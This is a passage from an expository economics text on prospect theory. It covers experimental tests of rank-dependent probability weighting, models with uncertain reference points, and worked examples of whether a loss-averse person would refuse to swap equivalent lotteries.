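| Outcome in dollars | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| +6 | 0.239 |
| +4 | 0.097 |
| +2 | 0.085 |
| −1 | 0.105 |
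| −3 | 0.119 |
| −5 | 0.231 |

The largest gain and the largest loss each get more weight than their probability, and everything in between gets less. Whether a small probability is overweighted therefore depends on which outcome it belongs to. For example, a one-in-six chance gets nearly three times as much weight when it belongs to the largest gain as when it belongs to the smallest gain. Economists call this property rank dependence. It prevents the dominance flaw, and experiments can test whether people think this way.

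### Testing whether rank matters

Tversky and Kahneman did not expect the cumulative rule to be accurate in detail. They suspected that decision weights also depend on the number of outcomes and how far apart they lie. For a long time few experiments could have shown this, because most researchers fitted the theory to two-outcome lotteries. Bernheim and Sprenger also show that whether the 1992 data look rank-dependent can depend on the formulas assumed for value and weight. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, similarly object that much of the literature estimates only some of the theory's parameters or borrows them from earlier studies. They estimated the full set from the choices of undergraduates and MBA students who faced real losses.

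Bernheim and Sprenger designed a test that needs no formulas. Suppose a lottery pays 24 dollars with probability 0.3, 18 dollars with probability 0.3, and a third prize with probability 0.4, and the 24-dollar prize is then raised to 29. Bernheim and Sprenger call the amount by which the 18-dollar prize must fall to make the person like the two lotteries equally the equalizing reduction. For someone who goes by expected value, the equalizing reduction is 5 dollars, because the two prizes are equally likely.

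The third prize is the same before and after the change, so its size should not affect the answer in expected utility theory or under separate weighting. Under cumulative weighting its size should matter, because it determines the rank of the 24-dollar prize. *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), an earlier draft of the same paper, calculates the effect for a person with the standard parameters. If the third prize is 30 dollars, the 24-dollar prize ranks second and has a weight of 0.164, and the person gives up 1.67 dollars. If the third prize is 23 dollars, the 24-dollar prize ranks first and has a weight of 0.318, and the person gives up 3.22 dollars.

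The subjects gave up almost the same amount in both cases, an average of $4.34 when the third prize was the largest and $4.32 when it was in the middle. Across three sets of probabilities, the change in the equalizing reduction stayed between −3 and +3 percent, and the estimates rule out changes in the weights larger than 7 percent. The same subjects also valued ordinary two-outcome lotteries. Those answers produced the usual curved weighting function, which implied changes of 22 to 46 percent.

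Cumulative prospect theory could still hold if these people weighted probabilities linearly, because rank would then make no difference. Bernheim and Sprenger tested this by changing the probabilities while keeping the ranks fixed. If weights were proportional to probabilities, the equalizing reduction would change in proportion to the ratio of the two prizes' probabilities, but it did not. The answers implied a weighting function about 19 percent flatter between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Under cumulative prospect theory, the two results contradict each other, because the first requires the weighting function to be linear over a range where the second implies that its slope changes. Separate weighting is consistent with both results.

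But separate weighting failed the next test. Bernheim and Sprenger split a prize into two nearly equal prizes, each with half the probability, as in the raffle tickets above. They chose the probabilities so that separate weighting predicted a sizable increase in the lottery's value, while cumulative weighting predicted almost no change. The subjects valued the split lottery clearly less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight outcomes separately but also have "complexity aversion", a dislike of lotteries with many outcomes because these are harder to understand.

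### The replies

Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment*, replied within weeks that the experiment had measured rules of thumb instead of preferences. The most obvious rule is cancellation. If both options include a 40 percent chance of 30 dollars, a person may ignore it and compare what is left. Her answers will then show no effect of rank, whatever her preferences are. Wakker had met this problem before, when he, Ido Erev and Elke Weber found no rank dependence in 1994. Three years later, Weber and Kirsner traced that result to cancellation and found rank dependence once they had prevented it.

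Bernheim and Sprenger had already run a smaller experiment without a common prize, again with no sign of rank dependence. Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022) then repeated the main test online with 697 people in seven conditions, in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*. They showed the lotteries as pictures and had each person draw from the probabilities 18 times to become familiar with them. In most conditions they also replaced 585 separate choices with nine decisions. This time the third prize could also be the smallest of the three, the case where the standard parameters predict the largest effect. The table compares those predictions with the average answers of the 93 people in the first condition.

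| Third prize | Predicted reduction | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 dollars (best) | 1.67 | 4.35 |
| 22 dollars (middle) | 3.22 | 4.27 |
| 3 dollars (worst) | 9.40 | 4.25 |

To prevent cancellation, Bernheim and colleagues also made the third prize differ by one dollar between the two options. The weights still changed by only a few percent. Subjects gave up more when the extra dollar was in their favor, so they were not ignoring the third prize.

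Wakker was not persuaded. He argues that people choose carefully only when the difference between the options is worth the trouble, and that 5 dollars is too little. Several of the new conditions multiplied all the prizes by 4 or 16, but this does not help if the difference stays at 5 dollars. Only one condition combined real payment with a larger difference, of 20 dollars, and there Bernheim and colleagues paid just one subject in twenty. Wakker saw a hint of rank dependence in the graph for this condition.

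The difference in that condition is in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. With prizes of 96 and 72 dollars, the standard parameters predict a reduction of 12.90 dollars when the 96-dollar prize ranks first and 6.70 when it ranks second, but the 89 subjects gave up about 14.10 and 16.30. The difference between these amounts is about twice its standard error, which could easily happen by chance somewhere among so many comparisons. If the difference is real, it resembles a pattern that Michael Birnbaum and William McIntosh reported in 1996, in which an outcome loses weight when it moves from the middle to either end. Wakker considers that pattern a more serious violation of the theory than finding no effect of rank.

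He also objects that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. This is true in general, but it matters little here because the predicted effect is so large. The standard parameters imply that the reduction should roughly double, but the change between the first two ranks, pooled over the seven conditions, was −1 percent with a standard error of 3 points.

The objection about rules of thumb is harder to settle. Bernheim and colleagues point out that confusion, fatigue or boredom would weaken every subtle feature of people's choices, yet people showed the usual curved response to probabilities in the same tasks. In *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger (2023)* (2024), Wakker answers that a rule of thumb need not govern every subject in every task. That is fair, but whatever the reason, people still responded to probability and not to rank in the kind of lottery where the theory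 predicts that rank should matter.

Wakker had criticized Bernheim and Sprenger for trying to separate the value function from the weighting function using lotteries with only one prize above zero, because the separation is mathematically impossible with such lotteries. In the same note, he concedes that their test of the bend did not rely on the resulting estimates.

A 2007 experiment by Enrico Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg provides better evidence for rank dependence. It used much the same method, but with larger differences, averaging about 13 dollars in 2021 money, and with events whose probabilities the subjects did not know. Most of its results supported rank dependence, but some weights changed when the ranks did not. Wakker's annotated bibliography lists 59 works that report violations of prospect theory. He defends the theory by arguing that far more findings support it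 and that nobody has a better one.

He has a strong case on the second point. Weighting each probability separately produces absurd values for lotteries with many outcomes, and most studies find the opposite of complexity aversion. Wakker found three papers in which people mainly disliked having an outcome split, nine in which they mainly liked it, and five with no clear tendency. Birnbaum found that people's hypothetical choices changed when he described a 15 percent chance of 50 dollars as a 10 percent chance and a 5 percent chance of the same sum. Neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory allows for this change. Bernheim and Sprenger saw no such effect when they split a prize into two identical ones and paid people for their choices.

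Wakker accepts, however, that separate weighting has some support for lotteries with up to about four outcomes. He cites several studies in which it fitted students' choices between such lotteries about as well as cumulative weighting did.

### What would survive without rank dependence

Most of the theory would remain if rank dependence failed, because the reference point, the value function, loss aversion and the finding that people overweight small chances do not depend on it. In the 1992 experiment, the median student valued a 5 percent chance of 100 dollars at 14 dollars and a 95 percent chance at 78. As the curved weighting functions predict, 22 of the 25 students sought risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided it for likely gains and unlikely losses. People also overweight small chances when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and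 Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, these students priced a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

Bernheim and Sprenger's result may count more strongly against theories in which the reference point is itself a lottery. In the best-known of these, by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, people compare each outcome with the whole range of outcomes they expected. The equalizing reduction should then jump when the third prize passes the 24-dollar prize, even if people weight probabilities linearly. Bernheim and Sprenger found no jump and conclude that these theories fail too. The predicted jump has the opposite sign to the one from cumulative weighting, so the two could in principle cancel out, but it would be a coincidence if they did so at three different sets of probabilities. The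 result does not directly count against the idea that Anna's box is her reference point, because in the theory built for that case she compares the two boxes in each possible situation, rather than comparing each outcome with the whole range she expected.

The choice between the two weighting rules matters only when a lottery has more than one possible gain or more than one possible loss. Under separate weighting, the gamble in the worked example would be worth −9.6 instead of −13.9, and Anna would still refuse it. Her swap of one sealed box for another has a single gain and a single loss, so both rules give it the same value. But when a contestant on *Deal or No Deal* has ten boxes left, a swap can change her prize in up to 90 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 90, and separate weighting would overweight every one of them.

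## Why the theory predicts refusing an exchange of equal options

Anna's swap has a gain and a loss only if she measures both boxes against the unknown contents of her own. The 1992 theory does not allow this, because its reference point is always a definite amount. As Schmidt and colleagues observe, it therefore cannot model the choices of people who hold something risky and can sell or exchange it, such as shareholders. Economists have addressed this limitation in different ways, which lead to different predictions about whether Anna will refuse.

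### With a fixed reference point she is indifferent

If Anna measures outcomes from the money she had before the game, each box is worth 0.421 × 57.5 = 24.2. If she already counts the 100 euros as hers, each box carries a 50% chance of losing 100 euros and is worth −58.8. The boxes also tie at any other fixed reference point, because they offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities and the formula uses nothing else once the reference point is fixed.

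A bonus of 1 euro breaks the tie. Measured from her earlier wealth, swapping now brings 101 euros or 1 euro and is worth 25.0, so she swaps, as she would under expected utility theory. Loss aversion, however strong it is, gives her no reason to keep her box, because neither box contains a loss from a reference point of zero and both contain the same loss from a reference point of 100.

### Comparing the boxes state by state

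Third-generation prospect theory, which Schmidt and his co-authors built on an earlier model of Sugden's, lets the reference point be a lottery. It describes a lottery by what it pays in each state of the world, or each way the uncertainty could turn out. Anna faces two states, one in which the money is in her box and one in which it is in the other box. In each state, the person subtracts what the held lottery pays from what the offered one pays. The theory then applies the usual procedure to these gains and losses, but ranks states instead of outcomes.

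In symbols, if h is the held lottery and f the offered one, the exchange is worth

V(f, h) = Σₛ v(f(s) − h(s)) × W(s)

where W(s) is the decision weight of state s. Keeping h produces a difference of zero in every state, so it is worth exactly zero, and the person exchanges only if V is positive. If h pays the same in every state, the formula reduces to ordinary cumulative prospect theory. The extension needs no new parameters, so anyone can apply it with estimates from older experiments.

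Schmidt and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery of 100 numbered tickets and a single prize of 100 pounds. A woman who holds ticket 1 considers exchanging it for ticket 2. The exchange costs her 100 pounds if ticket 1 wins and gains her 100 pounds if ticket 2 wins. Each outcome has a probability of 1 percent, and in the other 98 percent of cases the exchange makes no difference.

Cumulative weighting was meant to ensure that a person always prefers a lottery that stochastically dominates another. Under this way of comparing options, that holds when the reference point is fixed. When the reference point is uncertain, the theory guarantees only that she prefers an option that pays at least as much in every state and more in some. Anna's swap with a bonus does not meet that condition until the bonus reaches 100 euros, because with a smaller bonus there is a state in which swapping leaves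 her worse off.

### How large a bonus Anna needs

With the standard parameters, the plain swap comes to:

0.421 × 57.5 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −34.6

Keeping the box is worth zero, so she refuses. A bonus of b euros turns the gain into 100 + b and the loss into 100 − b. She is indifferent when

w+(½) × (100 + b)^0.88 = 2.25 × w−(½) × (100 − b)^0.88

which gives b = 46.5. The theory therefore predicts that Anna will turn down a swap with a bonus of 46 euros. She would be giving up a lottery that pays 146 or 46 euros to keep one that pays 100 or nothing. The bonus grows in proportion to the prize, so with 100,000 euros in the full box she would hold out for about 46,500.

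Changing one part of the theory at a time shows where the refusal comes from.

| Loss aversion (λ) | Probabilities | Value of a plain swap | Bonus that makes her indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | Weighted | −34.6 | 46.5 euros |
| 2.25 | Untransformed | −36.0 | 43.1 euros |
| 1 | Weighted | −1.9 | 4.3 euros |
| 1 | Untransformed | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all of the predicted reluctance to swap comes from loss aversion. Removing loss aversion by setting λ to 1 lowers the required bonus by 42 euros, while removing probability weighting lowers it by only 3.4 euros. Weighting has a small effect because an even chance of a loss gets only slightly more weight than an even chance of a gain, 0.454 against 0.421. Both weights are below one half, so weighting reduces the impact of both the gain and the loss. This is why the swap looks slightly worse without weighting, even though the required bonus is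 smaller.

The prediction is therefore as uncertain as λ. The required bonus is about 40 euros at the mean λ of 1.955 in the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues, about 19 euros at the 1.31 that Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated, and about 8 euros at the 1.07 that Yechiam and Zeif found for gains and losses of equal size. A bonus of 1 euro is too small at all of these values. Anna would refuse it even with a λ of 0.95, because of the slight tilt in the weights. But gain-seeking people with a λ below about 0.93 should want to swap even without a bonus.

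Schmidt and colleagues prove a more general result for the case in which gains and losses have the same exponent and the same weighting function. Take any two lotteries f and g, and add the value of exchanging g for f to the value of exchanging f for g, each time measured from the lottery given up:

V(f, g) + V(g, f) = (1 − λ) × (a positive number)

The positive number is the weighted value of all the differences between the two lotteries, counted as gains. If λ is above 1, the sum is negative, so a person who wants to make the exchange will not want to reverse it once the new lottery has become her reference point. For Anna's boxes, the two exchanges are mirror images and have equal values, so both values must be negative.

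The theory also predicts that she would sell her box for no less than 73.3 euros, because selling means losing the rest of the 100 if the box is full. If she did not own the box, she would pay no more than 26.7 euros for it. If she owned nothing and could choose between the box and a sure sum, she would take any sum above 37.4 euros. One of the theory's main purposes was to explain why sellers of lotteries ask so much more than buyers offer.

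Its other purpose was to explain preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another but ask a higher price for the one they rejected. Suppose one bet pays 12.50 euros with probability 0.8 and the other pays 50 with probability 0.2. With the standard value function and untransformed probabilities, the theory predicts that a person chooses the safer bet but would sell it for 11.50 euros and ask 17.10 for the riskier one. Selling the riskier bet means possibly giving up 50 euros, and loss aversion gives that possible loss extra weight, which raises the asking price. Schmidt and his co-authors found the same pattern over a wide range of plausible parameters. They don't claim to explain preference reversal completely, since psychologists have found other causes.

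### Comparing whole distributions

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Kőszegi and Rabin let the reference point be uncertain in another way. They take it to be what the person recently expected, assuming that she expected correctly. They applied the model to monetary risk a year later. There, Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, give the utility of ending up with wealth w when the reference level is r as

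u(w | r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

The first term is ordinary utility from wealth, and the second is the pleasure or pain of doing better or worse than r. If r is uncertain, the person compares each outcome with every level she thought possible and takes the average. For an outcome distribution F and a reference distribution G, this gives

U(F | G) = ∬ u(w | r) dG(r) dF(w)

The model uses untransformed probabilities and does not depend on which outcome goes with which state. If Anna wins 100 euros, she compares that with what she had expected, a half chance of 100 and a half chance of nothing, whichever box the money came from.

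For small stakes, we can treat both terms as linear and ignore Anna's other wealth, which is the same for both boxes. Let a euro of gain add 1 unit of utility and a euro of loss subtract 2.25, in addition to the utility of the money itself. If she keeps her box, there are four equally likely pairs of outcome and reference level.

| Outcome | Reference level | Gain or loss | Gain-loss utility |
|---|---|---|---|
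| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | −100 | −225 |
| 100 | 0 | +100 | +100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average gain-loss utility is −31.25. Adding the expected 50 euros gives a total of 18.75. Swapping produces the same four pairs with the same probabilities, so it is also worth 18.75, and Anna is indifferent. Whether she had expected to keep her box or swap it doesn't matter, because either way she expected a 50% chance of 100 euros. With a bonus of 1 euro, swapping is worth 21.06 and she accepts.

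Any theory that values options only by the probabilities of their final amounts predicts indifference between Anna's two boxes, because those probabilities are the same for both. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, studied a version of the model in which the choice itself sets the expectation. They proved that, with a linear gain-loss function and a requirement that better lotteries rank higher, this version is exactly the overlap of two older theories, rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility. Both theories value an option by its probability distribution, so this version also predicts indifference between the boxes.

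People can demand more for a lottery than they would pay for it and still be willing to swap it for an identical one. With the numbers above, Anna would sell her box for 50 euros, but she would pay only about 38 euros for one if she had expected no gamble. Kőszegi and Rabin call this an endowment effect for risk, meaning that a person who already expected a risk is less averse to it than one who did not.

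Kőszegi and Rabin grant that comparing options state by state seems more realistic in some cases, but they find it implausible that the owner of a lottery would become strongly risk-seeking when offered a sure sum for it, as Anna does when she turns down 73 euros for a box worth 50 euros on average. Schmidt and his co-authors object that Kőszegi and Rabin's approach leads to a paradox. If a loss-averse person prefers her own ticket to an equivalent one, a theory that describes both tickets only by their probabilities implies that she prefers a lottery to itself.

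That objection is weaker than it seems. We get a strict preference for keeping the box only if we value keeping at zero, by comparing the box with itself state by state, but value the swap by averaging over all the pairs. Kőszegi and Rabin's formula averages in both cases, so it gives a tie. The bigger problem is that their model cannot represent a refusal at all. If people do refuse such swaps, something outside the model has to explain it.

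### The proof that contestants always refuse

Blavatskyy and Pogrebna claim that their prediction for *Deal or No Deal* holds "irrespective of the location of a reference point". They let the reference point be r + xᵢ, where xᵢ is the unknown prize in the contestant's box and r is a constant no smaller than her private wealth w.

1. Keeping the box leaves her position unchanged and has a value of zero.
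2. Exchanging a box that holds xᵢ for one that holds xⱼ takes her to w + xⱼ, which she compares with r + xᵢ.
3. The notary fills the boxes at random. For any two prizes, she is therefore as likely to trade the smaller for the larger as the larger for the smaller.
4. The loss from the downward trade outweighs the gain from the upward one, because of loss aversion.
5. Under an assumption about the shapes of w+ and w−, the total over all pairs is negative, so she refuses.

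If r equals w, the first step is correct, and the argument uses the same state-by-state comparison as third-generation prospect theory. If r is larger than w, keeping the box is not worth zero, because she ends up with w + xᵢ and compares it with r + xᵢ. She falls short by r − w whatever the box contains. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna include this shortfall in the value of swapping but leave it out of the value of keeping.

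The omission can reverse the result, as Anna's two boxes show.

| r − w | Value of keeping | Value of swapping | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −34.6 | Keep |
| 50 euros | −70.4 | −70.8 | Keep, but only just |
| 100 euros | −129.5 | −108.2 | Swap |

When r exceeds her wealth by 100 euros, keeping the box means a certain loss of 100, and swapping means an even chance of losing 200 or nothing. People with the standard value function gamble to avoid a sure loss, so she swaps. She switches from keeping to swapping when r − w is about 51 euros. A contestant who had hoped for more money than she can now expect could therefore be eager to swap, for reasons central to prospect theory.

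Blavatskyy and Pogrebna treat Kőszegi and Rabin's model as the case where r is Anna's private wealth plus the winnings she rationally expects. That would make r − w equal to 50 euros and put her reference point either 50 or 150 euros above her private wealth, depending on her box. In Kőszegi and Rabin's own model, it would be either 0 or 100 euros above. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's version counts the same money twice, because it adds the expected winnings to the contents of the box. Their proof also compares boxes state by state, which Kőszegi and Rabin's model does not do. That model is therefore not a special case of the argument, and it actually predicts indifference. Even on Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's reading, the refusal almost disappears, since a bonus of 1 euro is enough to make Anna swap.

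### Whether loss aversion is enough

The last step of the proof has a separate problem, which remains even when r equals w. Let d be the difference between two prizes, and let π+(d) and π−(d) be the decision weights of gaining and losing that amount. Loss aversion implies that the value U of swapping satisfies

U < Σ v(−d) × [π−(d) − π+(d)]

with the sum taken over all pairs of prizes. Since v(−d) is negative, this proves that U is negative if every loss gets at least as much weight as the equal gain. But Blavatskyy and Pogrebna assume that w+ rises faster than w− at small probabilities and more slowly after that, as experiments suggest. The largest changes then get more weight as gains than as losses, and their terms in the sum are positive. The conclusion does not follow from the assumption.

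Suppose twenty boxes remain, one with a large prize and the rest empty. A contestant who swaps gains the prize with probability 1/20 and loses it with probability 1/20. With the standard weighting functions, the gain has a weight of 0.132 and the loss a weight of 0.111. The swap is unattractive only if λ is greater than 0.132 / 0.111, or about 1.18. A contestant with a λ of 1.1 would therefore swap, even though she is loss-averse.

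The rarer the prize, the more loss aversion the prediction requires.

| Boxes or tickets, one prize among them | Chance of winning or losing it by a swap | λ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

The last row is the lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With a λ of 1.31, the holder of ticket 1 would want to exchange it for ticket 2. Schmidt and colleagues avoid this outcome by giving gains and losses the same weighting function, so that any λ above 1 is enough to make the holder refuse. If we take the 1992 formulas literally, even a λ of 2.25 is too small to produce a refusal once the chance of the prize falls below about one in 26,000, so the owner of a national lottery ticket should want to exchange it for another. We shouldn't infer much about ticket owners from this, because the formulas are unreliable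 for very small probabilities.

For the game show, the conclusion holds with the standard parameters. A swap is as likely to gain at least any given amount as to lose at least that amount, so in each layer from the previous section only the ratio of w+ to w− at that probability matters. With twenty different prizes, the least likely change is trading the smallest for the largest, which has a probability of 1 in 380. The ratio is about 1.58 at that probability and lower at higher ones. Anyone with a λ above 1.58 who measures gains and losses from the contents of her box will therefore refuse, whatever the twenty prizes are. Blavatskyy and Pogrebna's prediction is right for a person with typical 1992 preferences and that reference point, but it does not follow from loss aversion alone. The same two steps need attention in their version for contestants who anticipate later offers.

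### An equal exchange the theory expects people to accept

Random shuffling matters to the argument because it makes each possible gain from a swap as likely as a loss of the same size. Two lotteries can have the same payoffs and probabilities without this symmetry.

Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays that number in euros. Ticket B pays one euro less than the number, except that it pays 100 euros if the number is 1. Each ticket is equally likely to pay any whole sum from 1 to 100 euros, so both are worth 50.50 on average, and a person who looks only at probabilities is indifferent between them. But the owner of ticket A who exchanges it for ticket B loses 1 euro with probability 0.99 and gains 99 with probability 0.01. This is a fair bet, and with the standard parameters its value is:

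0.055 × 57.0 − 0.945 × 2.25 = +1.0

So she makes the exchange, and she would pay up to about 55 cents for it. The owner of ticket B faces the opposite bet, a 1 percent chance of losing 99 euros and a 99 percent chance of gaining 1. This bet has a value of −4.2, so she keeps her ticket. Both owners end up with ticket B, so the status quo doesn't determine their choice here.

This result comes from probability weighting, which hardly mattered for the two boxes. Without weighting, exchanging A for B has a value of −1.7, and the owner of A refuses. Weighting raises the 1 percent chance to 5.5 percent, and λ would have to be above 3.3 to cancel the effect. Vaidanis and Kountouris compare definitions of loss aversion that all use actual probabilities, so even those under which a person refuses every fair bet don't rule out the exchange in the full theory.

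The example depends on the weighting function at very small probabilities, where it is least reliable. If the chance of the large gain is 5 percent and the bet remains fair, winning 19 euros or losing 1, its value is about −0.2 and the person refuses. The value becomes positive when the chance falls just below 4 percent. Even so, prospect theory does not predict a preference for the status quo in every exchange. It predicts one when gains and losses are balanced, and a stronger one when the exchange carries a small risk of a large loss.

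### Evidence from buying and selling prices

The state-by-state reference point also affects the prices the theory predicts. In *Empirical evaluation of third-generation prospect theory*, Birnbaum (2017) tested the theory by re-analyzing earlier experiments in which people stated the most they would pay for a gamble and the least they would accept for it. He found that three of the theory's implications fail.

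A gamble that pays 96 dollars with probability 0.90, 14 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.05 dominates, and so is better than, one that pays 96 with probability 0.85, 90 with probability 0.05 and 12 with probability 0.10. Third-generation prospect theory implies a higher buying and selling price for the better gamble. When 66 undergraduates priced four such pairs, the worse gamble got the higher median price in all eight comparisons. The average price was 63.31 dollars for the worse gambles and 55.11 for the better ones.

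Another test used gambles with three equally likely prizes. Buyers and sellers priced two gambles, one with prizes of 39 and 45 dollars and the other with prizes of 12 and 96, and the third prize was the same in both. If the third prize is 2 dollars, 96 is the best outcome and 12 is in the middle, so the standard weights favor the gamble with 12 and 96. If the third prize is 148 dollars, 96 drops to the middle and 12 becomes the worst outcome, so the same weights favor the gamble with 39 and 45. The average prices from 46 participants favored the opposite gamble in both cases.

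These results count more against cumulative weighting than against the prediction that Anna will refuse to swap, because they require gambles with at least three outcomes and her exchange has only one gain and one loss. Birnbaum explains them without loss aversion, using an older theory called configural weighting, in which buyers give more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes and sellers give more weight to its better ones. On prices for 63 two-outcome gambles, a six-parameter version of this theory had about one-nineteenth the squared error of third-generation prospect theory, which had eleven parameters. If Anna valued her own box as a seller and the other as a buyer, this theory would also predict that she would refuse to swap, so her refusal alone would not establish loss aversion.

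The remaining test directly concerns the reference point. Suppose Anna would pay at most P euros for a box with an even chance of containing 100 euros or nothing. If she buys it at that price, she gains 100 − P if the box is full and loses P if it is empty. If she already owned the box and sold it for 100 − P, she would gain 100 − P if it was empty and lose P if it was full. Because the chances are even, these are the same bet, so if she is indifferent to buying at P, she must also be indifferent to selling at 100 − P. Her buying and selling prices must therefore add up to 100, as 26.7 and 73.3 do. Birnbaum calls this property complementary symmetry. For an even chance of any two sums, the buying and selling prices should add up to the total of those sums.

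He found that they added up to less in all 36 cases where the sums differed, and that the shortfall grew with the distance between them. The table compares median prices for two of the gambles with two sets of predictions from the standard parameters. In one set the seller measures gains and losses from the gamble she holds, and in the other from her wealth without it. The buyer owns no gamble, so the predicted buying price is the same in both.

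| Even chance of | Price | Measured from the gamble | Measured from wealth without it | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 or 60 dollars | Buying | 51.2 | 51.2 | 50 |
| 48 or 60 dollars | Selling | 56.8 | 53.0 | 54 |
| 12 or 96 dollars | Buying | 34.5 | 34.5 | 25 |
| 12 or 96 dollars | Selling | 73.5 | 45.0 | 50 |

The buyers were even more cautious than the theory predicts. The sellers of the riskier gamble asked for 50 dollars, less than its expected value of 54 and far below the 73.5 a loss-averse owner should demand. The sellers' answers are much closer to those of people who do not yet treat the gamble as their own.

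Changing the value function or λ cannot repair this. In *On reference dependence and complementary symmetry* (2022), Lewandowski and Woźny show that the property follows from how the theory defines the two prices, whatever the person's preferences and even if she does not know the probabilities. The failure must therefore lie in the definition of gains and losses. To find out where, they also asked for a selling-short price, the least a person would accept for promising to pay out whatever the lottery yields. If sellers measure gains and losses from the lottery they hold, selling it and making such a promise are the same bet, because in both cases the person receives a fixed sum and loses the payoff. If sellers measure from their wealth without the lottery, only the promise can produce losses, and only the selling-short price should satisfy the property when combined with the buying price.

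In experiments in Warsaw and at the University of Virginia, individual participants' buying and selling prices rarely satisfied the property, while their buying and selling-short prices satisfied it more often. Lewandowski and Woźny conclude that the data refute the uncertain status quo as the reference point and favor initial wealth instead. If Anna thinks about her box the way these sellers thought about their lotteries, she has a fixed reference point and no reason to refuse a swap. But naming a price may itself lead people to think of the lottery as money they do not yet have, and someone offered another box does not have to name a price.

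## How the prediction changes when choices come in sequence

Under cumulative prospect theory, Anna can value two lotteries equally when she first chooses between them but unequally once she holds one. Suppose lotteries A and B each pay 100 euros with probability 0.5. Each has its own draw, so both can win or both can lose, which was impossible with the two sealed boxes.

### A choice and then an exchange offer

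In the fresh choice, Anna holds neither lottery and measures both against the money she has, so each is worth 24.2 to her, the same as the sealed boxes. Suppose she takes A, and the host then offers her B in exchange. If A has become her reference point, she compares the two lotteries in four equally likely states.

| A pays | B pays | Change if she exchanges A for B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
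| 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 0 | 100 | +100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain and the loss each have a probability of 0.25, which gives the gain a weight of 0.291 and the loss a weight of 0.294. The exchange is worth

0.291 × 57.5 − 0.294 × 129.5 = −21.3

So she refuses the swap. Because A and B pay the same half the time, she is less reluctant than she was with the sealed boxes, where the swap was worth −34.6.

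Now let the host raise B's chance of winning to q. In a fresh choice, anything above 0.5 is enough to make Anna pick B. But if she already holds A, exchanging it brings a gain with probability 0.5q and a loss with probability 0.5(1 − q). The gain and the loss are the same size, so the 100 euros cancel out and she is indifferent when

w+(0.5q) = 2.25 × w−(0.5(1 − q))

This gives a q of about 0.81. She would rather keep a lottery worth 50 euros on average than take one worth 80.

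Probability weighting matters more here than it did for the bonus on the sealed boxes. Without it, B would need only a 0.69 chance of winning. As B improves, the case in which A wins and B does not becomes rarer, and people overweight rare losses. At the point of indifference, that case has a probability of just under 0.1 and a weight of about 0.17. Weaker loss aversion still lowers the threshold a great deal. It is 0.77 at a λ of 1.955, 0.62 at 1.31, and 0.54 at 1.07.

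This assumes that the reference point moves immediately from Anna's earlier wealth to the lottery she has just chosen. If it has not moved by the time the host makes his offer, she is still indifferent between A and B, and she accepts any offer that improves B.

### When the reference point lags behind

The speed of this move also determines what Anna does after an exchange. Suppose the host offers her 35 euros to exchange A for an equally good B. She accepts, because with the standard parameters about 32 euros is enough. He then offers to reverse the exchange and let her keep the money.

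If B is now her reference point, going back to A is worth −21.3, so she refuses and would want another 32 euros to switch. If A is still her reference point, going back gives her a sure gain of 35 euros, worth 22.8, while keeping B is worth 2.1. She would give up more than 32 of those 35 euros to return to A.

Adding a third lottery, C, with the same prize and chance of winning but a separate draw, further distinguishes the possibilities. Someone who holds B but still measures gains and losses from A has no reason to prefer B to C, since neither is the lottery she started with.

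| What she measures from | Holds A, offered B | Has swapped to B, offered A | Has swapped to B, offered C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wealth before the game | Indifferent | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| The first lottery she held | Refuses | Accepts | Indifferent |
| The lottery she holds now | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

If the host keeps offering Anna swaps on equal terms and her reference point adjusts quickly, the theory predicts that she will keep refusing, even after something has induced her to swap once. If her reference point adjusts slowly, the theory predicts that she will undo any swap at the first opportunity.

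Little direct evidence shows whether a lottery becomes a reference point, or how fast. Smith (2018), in *Lagged Beliefs and Reference-Dependent Utility*, used a lottery to give people an uncertain reference point and found that it had no effect on how much they valued a commodity. This counts against theories in which recent expectations set the reference point, but it is only indirect evidence about exchanging one lottery for another. Wang (2025), in *Using Equivalent Offsets to Test Reference Dependence*, registered an experiment with a more general test. If a payoff and the reference point both rise by 1 euro, the effects on a person's choice should cancel out, so a researcher can try several candidate reference points and see which one produces the cancellation.

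### Why the theory cannot be solved backwards

So far Anna has considered each offer on its own. If she expects more offers, she has to plan, and expected utility theory provides an easy way to do it. She works out the best choice at the last decision, replaces that decision with the choice's expected utility, and moves back one step. This works because the chance of reaching a decision multiplies the expected utility of every option there by the same number, so it cannot change their order. The method relies on the independence axiom, which is that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two a person prefers.

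Cumulative prospect theory does not assume this axiom. Suppose Anna has a raffle ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning. If she wins, she can choose between a sure 40 euros and a 50 percent chance of 100 euros. The table gives the value of each option before and after she wins.

| | Sure 40 euros | Even chance of 100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Before the raffle | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| After winning it | 25.7 | 24.2 |

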